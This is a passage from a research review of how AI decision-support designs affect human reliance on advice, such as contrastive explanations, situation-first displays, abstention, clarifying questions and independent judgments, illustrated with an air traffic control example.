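| Advice compared with the participant's stated choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

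People learned more from an explanation that compared the AI's suggestion with the choice they were predicted to make than from an ordinary explanation (p = 0.02). They also felt freer to make their own decisions. But they were no more accurate while they had help, and they followed wrong advice just as often. This may be partly because, when the AI was wrong, the researchers compared its suggestion with another wrong option that people were less likely to choose, so the comparison never included the right answer.

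When participants gave their own choice first, the AI could compare its advice with that exact choice. Those who were right when the AI was wrong could then see their answer next to the wrong advice, but this group still followed wrong advice about as often as the others. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that explaining why a person's own choice was worse than the AI's was especially persuasive. These participants also felt less competent and less free than those whose choice the AI had predicted, perhaps because the AI seemed to be criticising them.

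An explanation can also be unhelpful if the system wrongly predicts which alternative the operator has in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software agents that plan using beliefs and goals. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but people didn't consistently prefer them. In one scenario, the explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know if they had never considered tossing it.

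Explanations also compete for attention with the facts they describe. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurse-scheduling experts valued the explanations but didn't accept significantly more or less advice because of them. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on.

### Showing the situation first

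A system can keep the operator's attention on the facts by presenting them before the recommendation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes an experiment in which 180 online participants decided whether to approve or abort Mars probe landings. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the probe's angle of entry, and some of these participants also answered questions about this information. Others saw none of it. Everyone then looked at charts of the planned landing, made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

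For half of the participants, the AI was always right. Before these participants saw its recommendation, the answers of those who had seen the situation mostly matched the AI's 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who had not (p < 0.001). After seeing the recommendation, both groups agreed with it about 90% of the time.

For the other half, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. People who had seen the situation were less likely to end up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong (p < 0.001), but still did so in roughly 40% of those cases. They also found the task more demanding.

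The comparison group in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment never received the information about the situation, so the experiment shows that the information helped, but not that seeing it first did. The information was also unusually useful because the AI's errors depended on the weather. The researchers describe their technique as changing the order of information, but a test of order would give everyone the same information and vary only whether it came before or after the recommendation.

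### Withholding some of the advice

The simulations described earlier suggested that an adviser could save the operator's time by speaking only when its advice is likely to help. But the simulated people could not react badly when the adviser stayed silent. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how real people respond. Its 455 online participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and every decision had two good options.

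One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial. On two decisions it displayed "No advice available", but the researchers had chosen those two at random. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that differed from the participant's first choice, so the acceptance rate for those decisions was the same as the switch rate.

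| Participants | Acceptance when the AI always advised | Acceptance when it was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of silence differed between self-rated experts and other participants (p = 0.016), although the drop among the others wasn't significant in itself. Silence also had a more favourable effect on the accuracy of final answers among self-rated experts than among the others (p = 0.036). Participants' actual accuracy at the start made no detectable difference to how they responded to silence.

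The AI's occasional silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of its advice more than it caused an increase. When self-rated experts started with a wrong answer, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% later. Those whose AI was sometimes silent accepted its advice 60.6% of the time before its first silence and 67.2% afterward.

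Wolczynski and colleagues think people who trust their own judgment get tired of weighing it against advice. Self-rated experts reported a lower mental burden with the AI that sometimes gave no advice. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the 15-point difference.

Another possibility is that the AI that always advised lost credibility by sometimes advising people to swap one good option for another. On the two decisions where the other AI stayed silent, the AI that always advised recommended one particular good option whatever the participant had chosen. There was no sign that self-rated experts who had met more disagreement became less receptive, but there were so few of them that this check could easily have missed an effect.

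### Asking questions before advising

A system can also prevent disagreements by asking people what they want. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 online participants everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock. Each task had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and one open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but people could choose whether to install it themselves.

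A chatbot asked half of the participants about two of the three preferences and followed their answers. It asked the other half nothing, and the researchers picked the preferences at random. Each participant received one correct reply and two that broke a requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
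| Accepted faulty replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

All three differences were significant. People who answered questions also felt better understood and more satisfied, though their general trust in the chatbot was no higher. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies suited them better. They also accepted more faulty replies, but this doesn't prove that they missed more errors, since people in the other group may have rejected some faulty replies because they disliked the preferences those replies reflected. Participants who weren't asked questions described the error in 38% of faulty replies, compared with 30% for those who were, but this difference wasn't significant.

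Comparing results by the error's location gives clearer evidence. Among people who had answered questions, 37% described the error when it was in the part the chatbot hadn't asked about, compared with 23% when it was in a part the chatbot had asked about (p = 0.019). Someone who sees that a paragraph follows her answer may assume that it also meets the requirements. This comparison is also imperfect, because the preference in the part without a question was still random, which may have led people to read that part more critically.

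### Keeping the judgments separate

All of these designs leave the operator to decide whether the advice is better than her own judgment, which people often do badly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined an alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently and settles it.

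In estimates from ten existing datasets, which included diagnoses by dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists, this approach was right 4.45 percentage points more often on average than people who received AI advice. The difference arises when the person and the AI disagree.

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Right answer with AI advice | Right answer with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
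| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

In 100 cases, the second person accepts about eight more of the AI's correct answers than a person given the AI's advice would, but also about four more of its mistakes. The method is more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people its advice.

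It also depends on people being good at the task. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, and people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, then:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 69%, so always following the AI would be much better.

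The method needs a second person in a fifth to a half of cases. Some of its advantage may come from this extra help rather than from keeping the judgments independent. Researchers could check this by comparing the method with two people who both see the advice. Berger and colleagues obtained their results by pairing up recorded answers, so the doctors in the data never worked this way.

### Eight miles or 10.5?

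The table applies each design to the controller who prefers 8 miles of separation. The details are invented.

| Design | What would happen | Who took part in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable advice | She can narrow the 10.5-mile turn, within a limit | Students and online participants |
| Contrastive explanation | The display states what 10.5 miles gains and costs compared with 8 | Online participants |
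| Situation first | She studies the traffic before the advisory appears | Online participants |
| Withheld advice | The software suggests a turn only if 8 miles would cause a problem | Online participants, some self-rated experts |
| Questions | The software asks how much separation she wants | Online participants |
| Separate judgments | She enters her solution, and a colleague decides if it differs from the software's | Doctors and others, using recorded answers |

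None of these experiments involved air traffic controllers, and only the last used judgments by professionals. The earlier air traffic control projects came close to testing two of the designs. All the controllers in MAHALO could adjust the advised heading, so the experiment can't show whether that option made them more willing to use the advice. The storyboard in ARTIMATION, which experts liked less than the plain display, compared the software's solution with a less efficient alternative rather than the one the controller preferred.

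The best design for this controller depends on why the software suggests 10.5 miles. If it merely puts more weight on a wide margin than she does, the system could let her narrow the turn, or not suggest it at all, with little loss. Withholding the suggestion would need some care, because she might take silence to mean there was no conflict. The software could still warn her about the conflict and leave the solution to her.

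If the software recommends 10.5 miles because of a third aircraft, several of the designs could do harm. She might adjust the turn back to 8 miles and lose the protection it gave. Asking for her preferred separation would get the answer "8 miles" without showing whether she had seen the other aircraft. If the software then followed her answer, the results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that she might check its solution less carefully. A contrastive explanation could tell her that an 8-mile turn would bring her aircraft within four miles of the third one. She could check that on her radar and would know that the disagreement was about facts rather than preference.

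Separate judgments suit this case poorly because 8 and 10.5 miles would count as a disagreement even if both were safe, and a colleague who would leave 9 miles agrees with neither. The method would work better for a yes-or-no question, such as whether two aircraft are in conflict, as long as a second controller was free to answer in time.

A designer could also show a one-line comparison and let the operator adjust the turn, as long as the software checked each new heading against all the traffic. Bohlen and colleagues came closest to testing this, but their graphs explained the model as a whole and didn't compare a particular recommendation with what the operator would have chosen.
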